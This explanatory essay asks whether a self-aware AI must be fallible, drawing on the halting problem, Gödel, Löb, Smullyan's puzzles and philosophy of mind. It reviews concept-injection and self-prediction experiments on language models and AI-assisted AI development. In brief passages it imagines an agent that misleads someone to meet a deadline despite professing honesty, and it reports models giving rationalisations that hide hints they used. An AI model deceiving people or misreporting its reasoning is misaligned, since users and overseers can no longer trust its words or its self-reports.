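# Whether a self-aware AI must be able to err, and what fallibility means for AI that modifies itself

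## What self-awareness, error and infallibility mean in this question

An agent is fallible if it can reach a false conclusion, whether or not it ever does. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have offered several arguments that an artificial intelligence (AI) able to reason about itself must be fallible, or at least cannot establish that it is infallible. Some rest on theorems about what computers can work out, and others on the limits of any reasoner with finite time and memory. The question also matters in practice because AI systems now rewrite parts of their own instructions and code, and help build the systems that will replace them. A mistake in a rewrite can stay in the system and affect everything it does afterwards.

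The arguments do not all reach the same conclusion, and their conclusions are easy to confuse when "self-aware", "error" and "must" are vague.

### Reflection without consciousness

Here, a "self-aware" AI means a reflective agent, one that represents and reasons about its own beliefs, reasoning or code. Such an agent may or may not have experiences. A chess program that estimates how long its search will take, and ends the search early when little time is left, is reflective in a small way, but hardly anyone would call it conscious.

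In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered critics who claimed that no machine could be the subject of its own thought. He replied that a machine solving the equation x² − 40x − 11 = 0 has that equation as its subject matter, and that a machine can be its own subject matter in the same sense when it helps write its own programs or predicts the effect of a change in its own structure. He dealt separately with the demand that a machine feel pleasure at its successes and misery at its mistakes, which a machine could fail completely while still reasoning about its own code.

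A program can contain a full description of itself, even though the description is part of the program and so must also describe itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) explain the standard method in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. A quine, which is a program that prints its own source code, consists of a template and instructions that fill in the template with a copy of the template. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene generalises this method. For any computable rule f that turns every program text into another program text, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. If f turns a program into a simulation of that program for a fixed number of steps, then e simulates itself. Zhang and colleagues call this capacity introspection and distinguish it from self-awareness in the everyday sense. The theorem establishes only that such programs exist. According to their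 review, current language models have at best partial access to their own workings.

So self-reference alone produces neither paradox nor error. If reflective agents have to be fallible, the reason must lie in something further.

### Two kinds of error, and two things that are not errors

Turing also addressed the opposite complaint, that machines cannot make mistakes, and traced it to a confusion between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion. A machine makes an error of functioning when a fault causes it to depart from its program, as when a stray electrical charge flips a digit in a calculator's memory and the display reads 2 + 2 = 6. Philosophers usually exclude such faults by discussing abstract machines, which are mathematical objects and so cannot break down.

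An error of conclusion is a false output from a machine that runs as its program directs. It can occur only when people attach a meaning to the output, because symbols without a meaning are neither true nor false. Turing's crude example is a machine that types "0 = 1" over and over. His more serious one is a machine that draws general conclusions from observations, a method that will sometimes give false results however well the machine works. A program that has recorded ten thousand swans, all white, may print "all swans are white" without malfunctioning.

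On this definition, a software bug leads to errors of conclusion, because the machine executes the faulty line exactly as written. Most false statements by language models are also errors of conclusion, because the processor does the arithmetic correctly but the resulting sentence is untrue. The same category covers errors that result when an agent writes a bad line into its own code. The agent then runs its program as written, so testing the hardware will not reveal a fault.

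An agent can give a false answer without having reached a false conclusion. In one of Turing's sample dialogues, the answer to "Add 34957 to 70764" is 105621, which is too small by 100. He later explains that a machine built to pass for a human would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose. Such a machine may well have computed the right sum. The arguments about fallibility concern what an agent concludes, so they do not cover deliberate mistakes like these.

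An agent can be ignorant without making an error. Suppose a program has one second to find out whether a 300-digit number is prime, but its method needs an hour. When the second is up, the program is ignorant but has made no error. If it outputs "prime" anyway and the number isn't prime, it has erred. If it outputs "I don't know" or gives no answer, instead of risking a wrong one, it has abstained. Bounded rationality is the study of how well an agent can choose with limited time, memory and information. These limits often cause ignorance, but they lead to error only if the agent answers anyway.

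### Formal systems and the halting problem

The clearest example of an agent that avoids error by abstaining is a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs in a formal system. A formal system consists of an exact language, a set of starting formulas called axioms, and rules for deriving further formulas. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule, so a computer can check it line by line.

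A reasoner is sound if it proves only truths, and complete if it proves every truth in its domain. Either property is easy to get alone, since a program that proves nothing is sound and one that accepts every formula as proved is complete. Having both is harder, and the halting problem shows that in some domains no program can.

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Many cases are easy. Suppose, though, that someone offers a program H for all of them: H receives the text of a program and an input, and outputs "stops" or "runs forever". One can then write another program, D, which contains a copy of H and works like this:

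1. D receives the text of some program P.
2. D uses H to ask whether P stops when P receives its own text as input.
3. If H outputs "stops", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs anything else, D stops.

Suppose D receives its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D loops forever and H is wrong. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops and H is also wrong. H can avoid error only by giving neither answer. If it outputs "I don't know", D stops, and H has failed to report that D stops. If it never outputs anything, D waits at step 2 forever, and H has failed to report that D runs forever.

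This is a diagonal argument, a proof that constructs a case that does the opposite of whatever a given reasoner or check outputs about it. The name comes from a table with a row for every program and a column for every program text. D reverses the entries on the diagonal, where each program's row crosses the column for its own text.

Turing describes the result this way: if a machine is asked whether a certain other machine, suitably related to it, will ever answer "Yes" to any question, it will either answer wrongly or never answer. He adds that the theorem concerns machines with unlimited storage, and that a question one machine cannot answer correctly may be easy for another. One could patch H by adding the right answer about D, but the patched program would fail on its own version of D.

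The halting problem also limits theorem provers. If a prover were both sound and complete for statements about which programs stop, it could settle any case by going through all possible proofs in order until it found one showing that the program stops or one showing that it does not. One of the two statements is true, so completeness guarantees that a proof will turn up, and soundness guarantees that the proof can be trusted. This procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A sound prover must therefore leave some truths about which programs stop unproved.

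### Four claims in one sentence

"A self-aware AI must be fallible" can express at least four claims:

- It does err.
- It could err.
- It cannot show that it does not err.
- It must either err or sometimes abstain.

A correct theorem prover is a good test for all of them. Suppose its axioms are true, its rules are sound, and it reasons about programs, including its own source code. It prints a theorem whenever it finds a proof and otherwise keeps searching. It is a reflective agent by the definition above.

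This prover never prints a falsehood, so the claim that it does err is false. This is a serious problem for any argument that reflection alone leads to actual mistakes. A defender might fairly reply that a theorem prover is too narrow to count as an AI, and that a real one would have to guess, generalise from data and act before all the evidence is in. Turing made a similar point in a 1947 lecture, when he said that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. But the defender's reply changes the argument, because it attributes the errors to guessing and generalising rather than to self-awareness.

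Whether the prover could err depends on whether one means the abstract program or the physical computer that runs it. The abstract program cannot err, because no run of it ends in a false theorem. The computer can suffer an error of functioning and print "0 = 1", but so can a pocket calculator, so this kind of error has little to do with self-awareness. People also say "it could be wrong" to mean that they have not checked the axioms, which is a statement about their own evidence.

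The claim that the prover cannot show that it does not err concerns self-certification, in which an agent uses its own reasoning to establish that this reasoning is reliable. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent prover with a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. It therefore cannot prove its own soundness, since that would also prove its consistency. So the claim is true of the prover, even though the prover makes no mistakes. An outsider who accepts stronger axioms may be able to prove it sound.

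It is also true that the prover must either err or sometimes abstain, and the halting problem supplies a proof. This prover abstains. The proof does not depend on self-awareness, because D contains a copy of H, while H needs no description of itself. The proof requires only that the agent be a program and face questions about programs. It does not establish how often the problem will arise outside contrived cases like D.

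Of the four, only "it does err" entails that the agent actually makes a mistake, and the prover is a counterexample to it. An argument from the halting problem to the conclusion that every self-aware AI makes mistakes leaves out the possibility that the AI can abstain instead of giving a wrong answer.

### What self-modification covers at the end of 2026

The prover does not change its own code, but many current AI systems do. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that make lasting changes to their models, prompts (the written instructions they work from), memories, tools and workflows. One example is a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. It might add a standing instruction to its prompt to run the tests first, change the rule that selects examples for its later training, or revise the procedure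 by which it changes such rules and use the new procedure from then on. Pu and colleagues require this last kind of change for recursive self-improvement. They do not count a reminder that affects only the current task as a lasting change.

Working systems modify themselves at different levels. Zhang and colleagues list Self-Refine, which revises the text the model is working with; SkillRL, which builds a library of skills; GENOME, which changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training; and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the code that directs the model's work. They find that even the most elaborate of these systems depend on outside benchmarks to determine whether a change is an improvement.

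AI laboratories practise something looser, in which people and models build the next model together. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributions at its developer, Anthropic, in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. To "lead" means to complete most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, and Claude worked fully autonomously in none of the areas measured. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents raised their success rate on research tasks that take a human two to four hours from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training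 runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, an evaluation organisation, estimated that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders cannot fully check this assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Human researchers still direct the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and in June 2026 the company wrote that it had not reached that point. In a later stock-market filing, quoted in Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026),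 Anthropic wrote that it does not expect to be able to let Claude build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if the technology eventually allows it.

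## Whether an agent that represents itself must be able to misrepresent itself

An agent that rewrites itself relies on some representation of itself. For example, a coding agent that decides to change how it picks test cases needs to know how it picks them now, and if it is wrong about that, it may repair a fault it never had. Several twentieth-century philosophers argued, on different grounds, that a mind able to be right about something must also be able to be wrong about it. If they are correct, and if the point also applies to what an agent thinks about itself, then an agent that can reflect on itself can also be wrong about itself. These arguments are meant to show only that such errors are possible, not that reflective agents actually make them.

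### Representation and the power to get things wrong

Fred Dretske began with things that carry information but cannot be mistaken. Tree rings indicate a tree's age and smoke indicates fire, to take two examples from Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*. Feser (2010) retells Dretske's example of a malfunctioning doorbell. When a fault makes the bell ring with nobody at the door, the ringing is a natural sign of the fault, and there is nothing false about it. The person who hears it and believes that a visitor has come is wrong, because the content of that belief does not shift to match whatever caused it. Dretske concluded that a system has something like meaning only if it has the power to misrepresent. Applied to self-awareness, the argument runs:

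1. A state represents something only if its content does not simply follow whatever causes the state on a given occasion.
2. A system with such states can be in one of them when its content is false.
3. A reflective agent has states that represent its own beliefs, reasoning or code.
4. So a reflective agent can misrepresent its own beliefs, reasoning or code.

The argument has a gap between steps 2 and 4. In the passage Egan quotes, Dretske writes of a system's capacity for misrepresentation. A system can have that capacity because it is sometimes wrong about the weather, and it does not follow that it can be wrong about itself. Some beliefs also cannot be false, such as the belief that 7 is a prime number. So step 2 is plausible for a system as a whole, but step 4 needs it to hold for one particular subject, the system itself.

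Philosophers also dispute step 1. Noam Chomsky, whose view Egan discusses, regards talk of what an internal state is "about" as informal presentation that has no place in the science of the mind, and he would exclude misrepresentation for the same reason. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that theories like Dretske's, which tie the content of a state to what it tracks, have difficulty allowing for misrepresentation that is the same every time. Perhaps, for example, nothing is really coloured, and our experiences of colour are always wrong in the same way. If a self-modifying agent's picture of itself were wrong like this, its self-reports would all agree, and it would have little reason to look for a mistake.

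Donald Davidson argued in his 1975 essay "Thought and Talk" that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it might be mistaken. Understanding this requires grasping the distinction between true and false belief, which requires the concept of belief. Davidson points out in *Externalisms* that even a sceptic relies on this distinction, because there is nothing to doubt unless some beliefs are objectively true or false. On this view, every believer is a reflective agent and knows that it can err.

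The usual objection to Davidson's argument is that a dog barking up the wrong tree seems to have a false belief that the cat is up there, although the dog presumably has no concept of belief. Davidson was willing to deny that the dog has beliefs, and he would have to say the same of a simple theorem prover, so his argument does not apply to the prover. It also has the same gap as Dretske's, since someone who understands that beliefs can be false may still hold a few that can't be.

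Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a person who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation returns. The person has no definition of "S" and nothing to check an entry against except the impression that the sensation is the same, so no entry could count as wrong. Wittgenstein wrote that in this case "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", which means that we can't talk about "right" here. In the reconstruction in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, any possible language needs a difference between being right and seeming right, a private language has no such difference, and so it is impossible.

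According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, Wittgenstein's target was a language that only its originator could understand, because the things that define its words are necessarily inaccessible to anyone else. An AI's internal states are not inaccessible in this way, since engineers can read them out and copy them, so the AI's reports about those states can be false. The argument applies more strongly to an agent that has no check on itself. If an agent writes "values unchanged" in its log after every rewrite only because its values seem unchanged to it, the log is no better than the diary unless something else could show an entry to be wrong.

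D. M. Armstrong found a slogan in Wittgenstein: "If you can't be wrong, you can't be right either." Jackson (1973), in *Is there a good argument against the incorrigibility thesis?*, restates it as the testable principle that if a person cannot believe P falsely, that person cannot believe P truly either. The principle fails when P is "I exist", because nobody can believe this falsely, yet everyone who believes it is right. A milder version survives in Crispin Wright's view, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), that error has to be possible wherever someone is really applying a concept. For example, a person who has the concept of existence can misapply it to the Loch Ness monster. Like Dretske's condition, this view makes a thinker fallible in general but allows that some particular thoughts cannot be wrong.

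### Armstrong's self-scanner

Armstrong himself compared introspection with perception and argued that because perception can go wrong, introspection can too. *Armstrong et al. on inner sense* (Byrne and Paul, 2015) reproduces a passage in which he calls introspection a self-scanning process in the brain. He supported the comparison with a short proof. The awareness of a mental state is distinct from the state itself, and, as David Hume had argued, we can always conceive of one of two distinct things without the other. So someone could sincerely report a pain when there is no pain.

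Jackson rejects the step taken from Hume because two things can be distinct without being logically independent. A husband is distinct from his wife, but nobody can be a husband without having a spouse. Similarly, an object's colour is distinct from its extension in space, but nothing is coloured without being extended. The proof therefore fails, though Jackson does not claim that people are infallible about their pains. He concludes only that the burden of proof lies with those who think the matter settled.

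The comparison with a machine is stronger without Hume. If introspection is a chain of causes that takes time, then something can interrupt it. Bogardus accepts this conditional and argues in *What Certainty Teaches* that he is not a brain, because he is certain that he is not in excruciating pain and a brain could not be certain of that. Most philosophers would rather give up the certainty than accept his conclusion. An AI's self-monitoring is plainly a chain of physical events, so nobody has to make that choice for an AI.

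An agent that represents itself may be able to misrepresent itself only by malfunctioning. In a 2003 passage reproduced on an MIT OpenCourseWare handout (2015), Shaun Nichols and Steve Stich describe a monitoring mechanism that copies a belief p, puts "I believe that" in front of it and stores the result. They call it trivial to implement, and in software it would take a few lines. The abstract program makes no mistakes, because every sentence is true when the program writes it, so a false one could come only from a malfunction in the computer running it.

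Errors of conclusion arise when the scanner does more than copy, or when the original changes after being copied. An agent that deletes p but keeps "I believe that p" has a false belief about itself, even though every line of its code ran as written. Self-modification makes such cases common, because an agent that edits one of its modules also has to find and update every description of that module.

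Human mistakes about the self mostly involve interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kate, who trusts her mother but believes she doesn't because her therapist says so. It also describes experiments by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people said they chose a product for its quality, although all the products were identical and position had apparently driven the choice. Byrne and Paul add the example of Scarlett, who applies the word "red" a little too widely. When she says that a reddish-orange carrot looks red to her, she is wrong about how it looks to her because her concept is faulty. An AI whose notion of "confident" or "honest" was slightly off could misdescribe itself in the same way, even if its access to its own states was not at fault.

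### Thoughts that seem immune

René Descartes observed that a deceiver who controlled all his thoughts still could not make him wrong in thinking that he existed. Tyler Burge identified other thoughts that cannot be wrong, which he called self-verifying, such as "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet". Anyone who thinks this is also thinking that water is wet, so the thought is true whenever someone thinks it. Armstrong's gap between a state and the thought about it is absent here, because the thought contains the state.

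Alex Byrne proposes a rule that works similarly for beliefs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains: from p, infer "I believe that p". Nobody reasons from a premise without believing it, so anyone who follows the rule reaches a true conclusion, even if p is false. A person who wrongly believes that it is snowing, and infers "I believe that it is snowing", is still right about having that belief.

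Sydney Shoemaker defended a broader immunity. He argued that no rational creature with the concepts of belief and pain could be "self-blind", that is, able to know its own mental states only as an outsider would. A self-blind creature might judge "it is snowing, but I don't believe that it is". It could not tell others what it believes, and so could not cooperate with them, and it would watch itself take aspirin without grasping that it was in pain. Shoemaker held that in a rational creature with these concepts, believing p is partly believing that one believes p, and being in pain likewise involves believing that one is in pain. *Introspection and Distinctness* observes that this denies the separation between state and awareness on which Armstrong relied.

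Amy Kind has replied that even if rational creatures are never self-blind, an inner scanner might be what gives them their self-knowledge. Hilary Kornblith and Quassim Cassam doubt that beings as flawed as humans meet such a high standard of rationality. The condition of rationality matters even more for an AI, because a programmer can build a self-blind program just by leaving out the monitoring mechanism. Shoemaker could answer that such a program is not rational, or has no beliefs, but then we can't rely on his argument for any particular machine until someone has shown that the machine is rational in his sense.

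An agent that is about to rewrite itself can be sure that it exists and what it is thinking at the moment. If it is rational enough, it can also be sure what it believes. But it cannot learn from this kind of self-knowledge whether those beliefs are true, since Byrne's rule works equally well on false ones, or why it holds them, which is what Nisbett and Wilson's subjects got wrong.

Values are harder for an agent to represent accurately than momentary thoughts. Wanting something partly means being disposed to act in certain ways in situations that may never have arisen, and no present thought guarantees how the agent would act in them. An agent may sincerely think "I care about not deceiving people" and still mislead someone the first time it needs to do so to meet a deadline.

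Code seems more promising because a program can contain its own text exactly, but having the text is not the same as knowing what the program will do. For a language model, even having the text is difficult. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model able to modify itself completely would need an adequate description of its parameters and of the machinery that runs them, though not a literal copy of every weight. A shorter description leaves out details, and the model may fill them in wrongly.

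An agent can also make a self-description true after the fact. The philosopher Victoria McGeer points out that people who say what they want then try to act accordingly, so that their claims about themselves turn out true. An AI with access to its own code can do this more fully than a person can. If it describes itself as checking sources but its code has no such step, it can add one. But it must first observe itself correctly to notice the mismatch.

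### Concepts planted in a language model

Researchers can, roughly, set a language model's inner state at will and compare it with the model's report, which no philosopher could do with a person. A language model processes text in successive layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude models just before they answered the prompt "Tell me about [word]". He subtracted the average activations for other words and took the remainder as the model's representation of the concept. Then he told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its network, asked whether it detected one, and added that representation to its activations while it answered.

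A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed a thought, named the right concept and wrote coherently. It also had to report the thought before the word for the concept appeared in its answer, because otherwise it could have inferred the thought from its own text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. With nothing injected, the publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials. Lindsey ran the experiments before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, so the rates do not cover that model or any later one.

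The other 80% includes several kinds of failure. The model sometimes missed weak injections, and it produced garbled text at high strengths. After one injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and then added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Some of these failures are ignorance rather than error, since a model with an injected thought may be telling the truth when it says "I don't detect an injected thought", though it would be wrong to say "there is no injected thought".

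In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model reached a plainly false conclusion about its own intention. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and the model described the word as an accident in its next reply. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations that came before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its judgement about its intention depended on its earlier internal state, as introspection should, but this dependence also let an experimenter give it a false belief about what it had meant, much as one would expect from Armstrong's picture of a scanner.

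Lindsey tested several more mundane explanations. An injection might push the model towards answering "yes" to any question, so he repeated the injections with unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and it did not say "yes" more often. Or the model might say "yes" because doing so let it mention the concept. He therefore allowed it to discuss a concept of its choice whenever it detected nothing, and it still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials. He claims only indirect evidence that the model internally represents the state as its own.

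Other experiments have reproduced the effect but found it less consistent. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports no false alarms in 30 control trials with a Qwen model and 50 with a Llama model, but both models often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that 242 of 500 concepts reached a detection rate of at least 32%. The concepts' activation patterns explained 44.4% of the variation in detection rates, so detection depends heavily on which concept the experimenters inject.

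False alarms also depend on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B detected injections with 75.2% accuracy when the prompt had no extra document. Adding a document favourable to the idea of machine introspection lowered accuracy to 37.9%, largely because false alarms rose to 97%. A model is apparently much more likely to report that it has introspected after reading that it can.

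The main alternative explanation is that the models detect something odd without detecting that it lies in their own activations. In Lindsey's design the two occur together, because every injection makes the model's state unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated them with a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt steers the model towards a concept but nobody edits its activations. Four models with publicly available weights often mistook these trials for injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, which are not accessible outside Anthropic. They also point out that detecting injections reliably is not enough for introspection, since a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number crossed a threshold could do it.

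The dispute is about how to interpret the successes, and the errors are errors on either interpretation. The gaslight trials add another kind of error, in which a model may notice that something is wrong but attribute it to its own workings when it came from its input. This matters for self-modification because an agent that then edited its own code would be repairing the wrong thing.

### Models predicting their own behaviour

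Other researchers study whether a model has privileged access to itself, meaning information about itself that an outsider could not work out from the same evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an influential experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues, who trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it used information the records did not contain.

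*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the second model may predict the first poorly for reasons unrelated to introspection, such as different training data or a different tendency to generalise. Singh and colleagues add that a model could predict itself by simulating its own processing. That would count as privileged access, but not as a representation of its own states.

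Later results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict both their own answers and the other's, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The test therefore gave no sign of privileged access in these two fairly small models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its behaviour more than explanations by outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger. Some of this advantage may come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out such reasoning before answering.

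Some apparent self-knowledge needs no inside information. In work that Singh and colleagues later re-examined, researchers measured, layer by layer, whether a model's stored knowledge or a false statement in its prompt, such as that Rome is the capital of France, had more influence. They sorted the results into three groups and asked the model to predict which group each result fell into. Llama-3-70B was right in 46% of one set of cases and Gemma-3-27B in 48%. A simple classifier that saw only the initial encodings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 57%, respectively. The models may well have made their predictions in a similar way.

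Negative results also need careful interpretation. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test of whether models can judge sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next word. Models judged the temperature used for sentences that they or another model had written, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they were no more accurate about their own. But the software usually applies the temperature after the network has finished its calculation for each word. The network has no direct access to the setting, so its failure on this test reveals little about its access to its internal states.

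Evidence about a model's grammar is more telling, because the relevant facts are the probabilities the model itself assigns to sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models' stated judgements, for example on whether a sentence is grammatical, tracked their own probabilities no better than those of other models. The survey also covers experiments in which researchers hid hints to the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning, and when asked to explain biased answers they generally offered rationalisations, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did.

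*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. An agent without it can still learn about itself from its own behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, training on examples of its own behaviour substantially improved each model's predictions about itself, including on prompts from a source it had not trained on. Such knowledge generalises from past cases, like the belief that all swans are white, and a change to the agent's own code can make it out of date.

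## What a reflective agent can consistently believe about its own accuracy

An agent may also form beliefs about its overall accuracy, such as "I never make mistakes" or "some of my beliefs are false". We can rule out some of these by logic alone, without checking the agent's record, because acquiring a belief changes the agent that the belief is about. The computer scientist Donald Perlis (1988) gives an example in *Languages with Self-Reference II*. Suppose an agent has exactly two beliefs, A and B. If it notices this and comes to believe "I have exactly two beliefs", it has three, and the new one is false. If it had concluded "I have at least two beliefs", it would have been right.

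### An agent that believes it never errs

The logician Raymond Smullyan set many of the puzzles in *Forever Undecided* (1987) on an island where every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A visitor to the island believes every truth of elementary logic, and whenever he believes both X and "if X, then Y", he sooner or later believes Y. Smullyan calls such a visitor conceited if, for every proposition X, he also believes "if I ever believe X, then X is true".

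A native tells the conceited visitor, "You will never believe that I'm a knight." Let p stand for "the native is a knight". Because knights tell the truth and knaves don't, p is true exactly if the visitor never believes p. The visitor knows the rules of the island, so he believes this too, and he reasons as follows:

1. If I ever believe p, then p is false, because the native said that I never would.
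2. If I ever believe p, then p is true, because I never believe anything false.
3. So if I believed p, it would be both true and false. I will therefore never believe p.
4. The native said exactly that, so he is a knight, and p is true.

At step 4 the visitor believes p. The native said that this would never happen, so the native is a knave and p is false. Step 3 is also false. Every inference was valid, and the only false premise was the visitor's confidence in himself at step 2. Even if the island's rules fail and we can't tell what the native is, the visitor is still wrong to believe that he will never believe p, because he already does.

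Suppose a visitor has only true beliefs and makes no claim about his own accuracy. He never believes p, because believing it would make it false. That makes p true, so he never believes that p is false either. He stays undecided forever, which gives *Forever Undecided* its title. A sound theorem prover likewise leaves certain questions about which programs stop unanswered. An outsider who knows that the visitor is accurate can prove p. The visitor could use the same proof only if he also believed in his own accuracy, but he would then believe p, which would make it false.

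The belief in infallibility therefore causes the error, and an accurate agent without that belief avoids it. A visitor could also avoid it by doubting the island's rules. A formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic cannot do this, because Gödel showed how to construct a sentence p for which the system itself proves "p is true exactly if this system never proves p". A theorem prover that reasons about its own source code faces the same problem.

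### From a false belief to a contradiction

A visitor who believes both p and "I will never believe p" is in an odd state, but he hasn't strictly contradicted himself. Suppose he is also reflective enough that whenever he believes something, he believes that he believes it. Then he believes "I believe p", which contradicts "I will never believe p". In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so he will end up believing every proposition.

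Smullyan ranks reasoners by how much they know about their own reasoning. The more they know, the less they can safely believe about their own reliability:

| What the agent can do | What it believes about itself | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| It draws the logical consequences of its beliefs | "Whatever I believe is true" | It acquires a false belief |
| It also knows, whenever it believes "if X, then Y", that believing X would lead it to believe Y | "I will never believe something while believing that I don't" | It does just that |
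| It also notices each of its beliefs | "I will never believe something while believing that I don't" | It contradicts itself |
| It also knows that it notices each of its beliefs | "I will never contradict myself" | It contradicts itself |

The last row is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem with an agent in place of a formal system. The agent works out that if it believed the native to be a knight, it would believe both that it believes this and that it doesn't. Since it is sure it will never contradict itself, it concludes that it will never believe the native to be a knight. But the native said exactly that, so the agent decides he is a knight, and the contradiction follows.

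Martin Löb proved a more general theorem in 1955. In plain words, if an agent as reflective as the one in the last row believes "if I believe A, then A is true", it will come to believe A. This holds for any statement A, even if the agent has no evidence for it.

The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* introduces the proof with a joke argument for the existence of Santa Claus. Give the name S to the sentence "if S is true, Santa is real". Suppose S is true. Then what it states holds, and since S is true, Santa is real. This shows that if S is true, Santa is real. But that is S itself, so S is true, and Santa is real. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable" or, for an agent, with "believed". Let S be equivalent to "if I ever believe S, then A". An agent that believes "if I believe A, then A" can reason like this:

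1. Suppose I come to believe S. Then I will believe "if I believe S, then A". I will also notice that I believe S, so I will believe A.
2. If I believe A, then A is true. So if I ever believe S, then A is true.
3. That is just what S amounts to, so S is true.
4. Now I believe S. By step 2, A is true.

An agent that believes it is infallible accepts "if I believe that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it will come to believe that 0 = 1. Believing that it is consistent has the same effect, because an agent that is sure it will never believe "0 = 1" must also accept that conditional.

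The theorem can also benefit an agent. In one of Smullyan's stories, a man with rheumatism travels to the island for its mineral baths. His doctor has told him that if he believes in the cure, it will work. The man has no other evidence and doesn't know whether he will ever believe in it. Then a native tells him, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work." That statement serves as S, so the man comes to believe in the cure, and if the doctor was right, it works.

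A reflective agent can still trust particular beliefs. If it has a proof of A, it can believe "if I believe A, then A is true", because it already accepts A. It can't extend this trust in advance to everything it might prove, which also limits how far it can trust a successor's proofs.

Smullyan points out that an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency, so an agent's proof that it is consistent would be no reassurance. He compares relying on such a proof to believing that a man is honest because he says he always tells the truth. The lack of a proof doesn't count against a system either, since ordinary arithmetic is consistent but can't prove its own consistency.

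These results all concern agents that eventually draw every consequence of their beliefs. A language model does not do this, so printing "I never make mistakes" need not lead it into a contradiction. The claim is still false, because the model does make mistakes.

### Logics of belief that avoid the trap

Philosophers, economists and computer scientists often describe rational agents with formal logics of knowledge and belief. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that the most popular of these fail for agents that can think about sentences like S. Löb's proof needs four ingredients:

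- sentences like S;
- an agent that believes the consequences of its beliefs;
- an agent that believes every theorem of the logic;
- positive introspection, which means that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it.

The standard logics of knowledge, S4 and S5, include positive introspection and the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. The agent knows this axiom, as it knows every theorem, so by Löb's theorem it knows every statement, including the false ones. The standard logic of belief, KD45, allows false beliefs but has an axiom that an agent never believes a contradiction. The agent believes this axiom too, so by Löb's theorem it believes a contradiction.

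Ahrenbach rejects banning self-referential sentences as a way to avoid the problem, because people understand such sentences and game theory relies on one. "Common knowledge" of a fact can be defined by a sentence that states the fact and adds that everybody knows this very sentence.

He instead drops positive introspection, so an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it. To keep belief from becoming too loose, he requires that an agent believe a statement only if, as far as its beliefs go, it might know that statement. A weaker version replaces "as far as its beliefs go" with "as far as its knowledge goes". He rejects a stronger requirement, which he calls overconfident belief, under which the agent believes that each of its beliefs is knowledge. This requirement would bring back positive introspection, and Löb's theorem with it.

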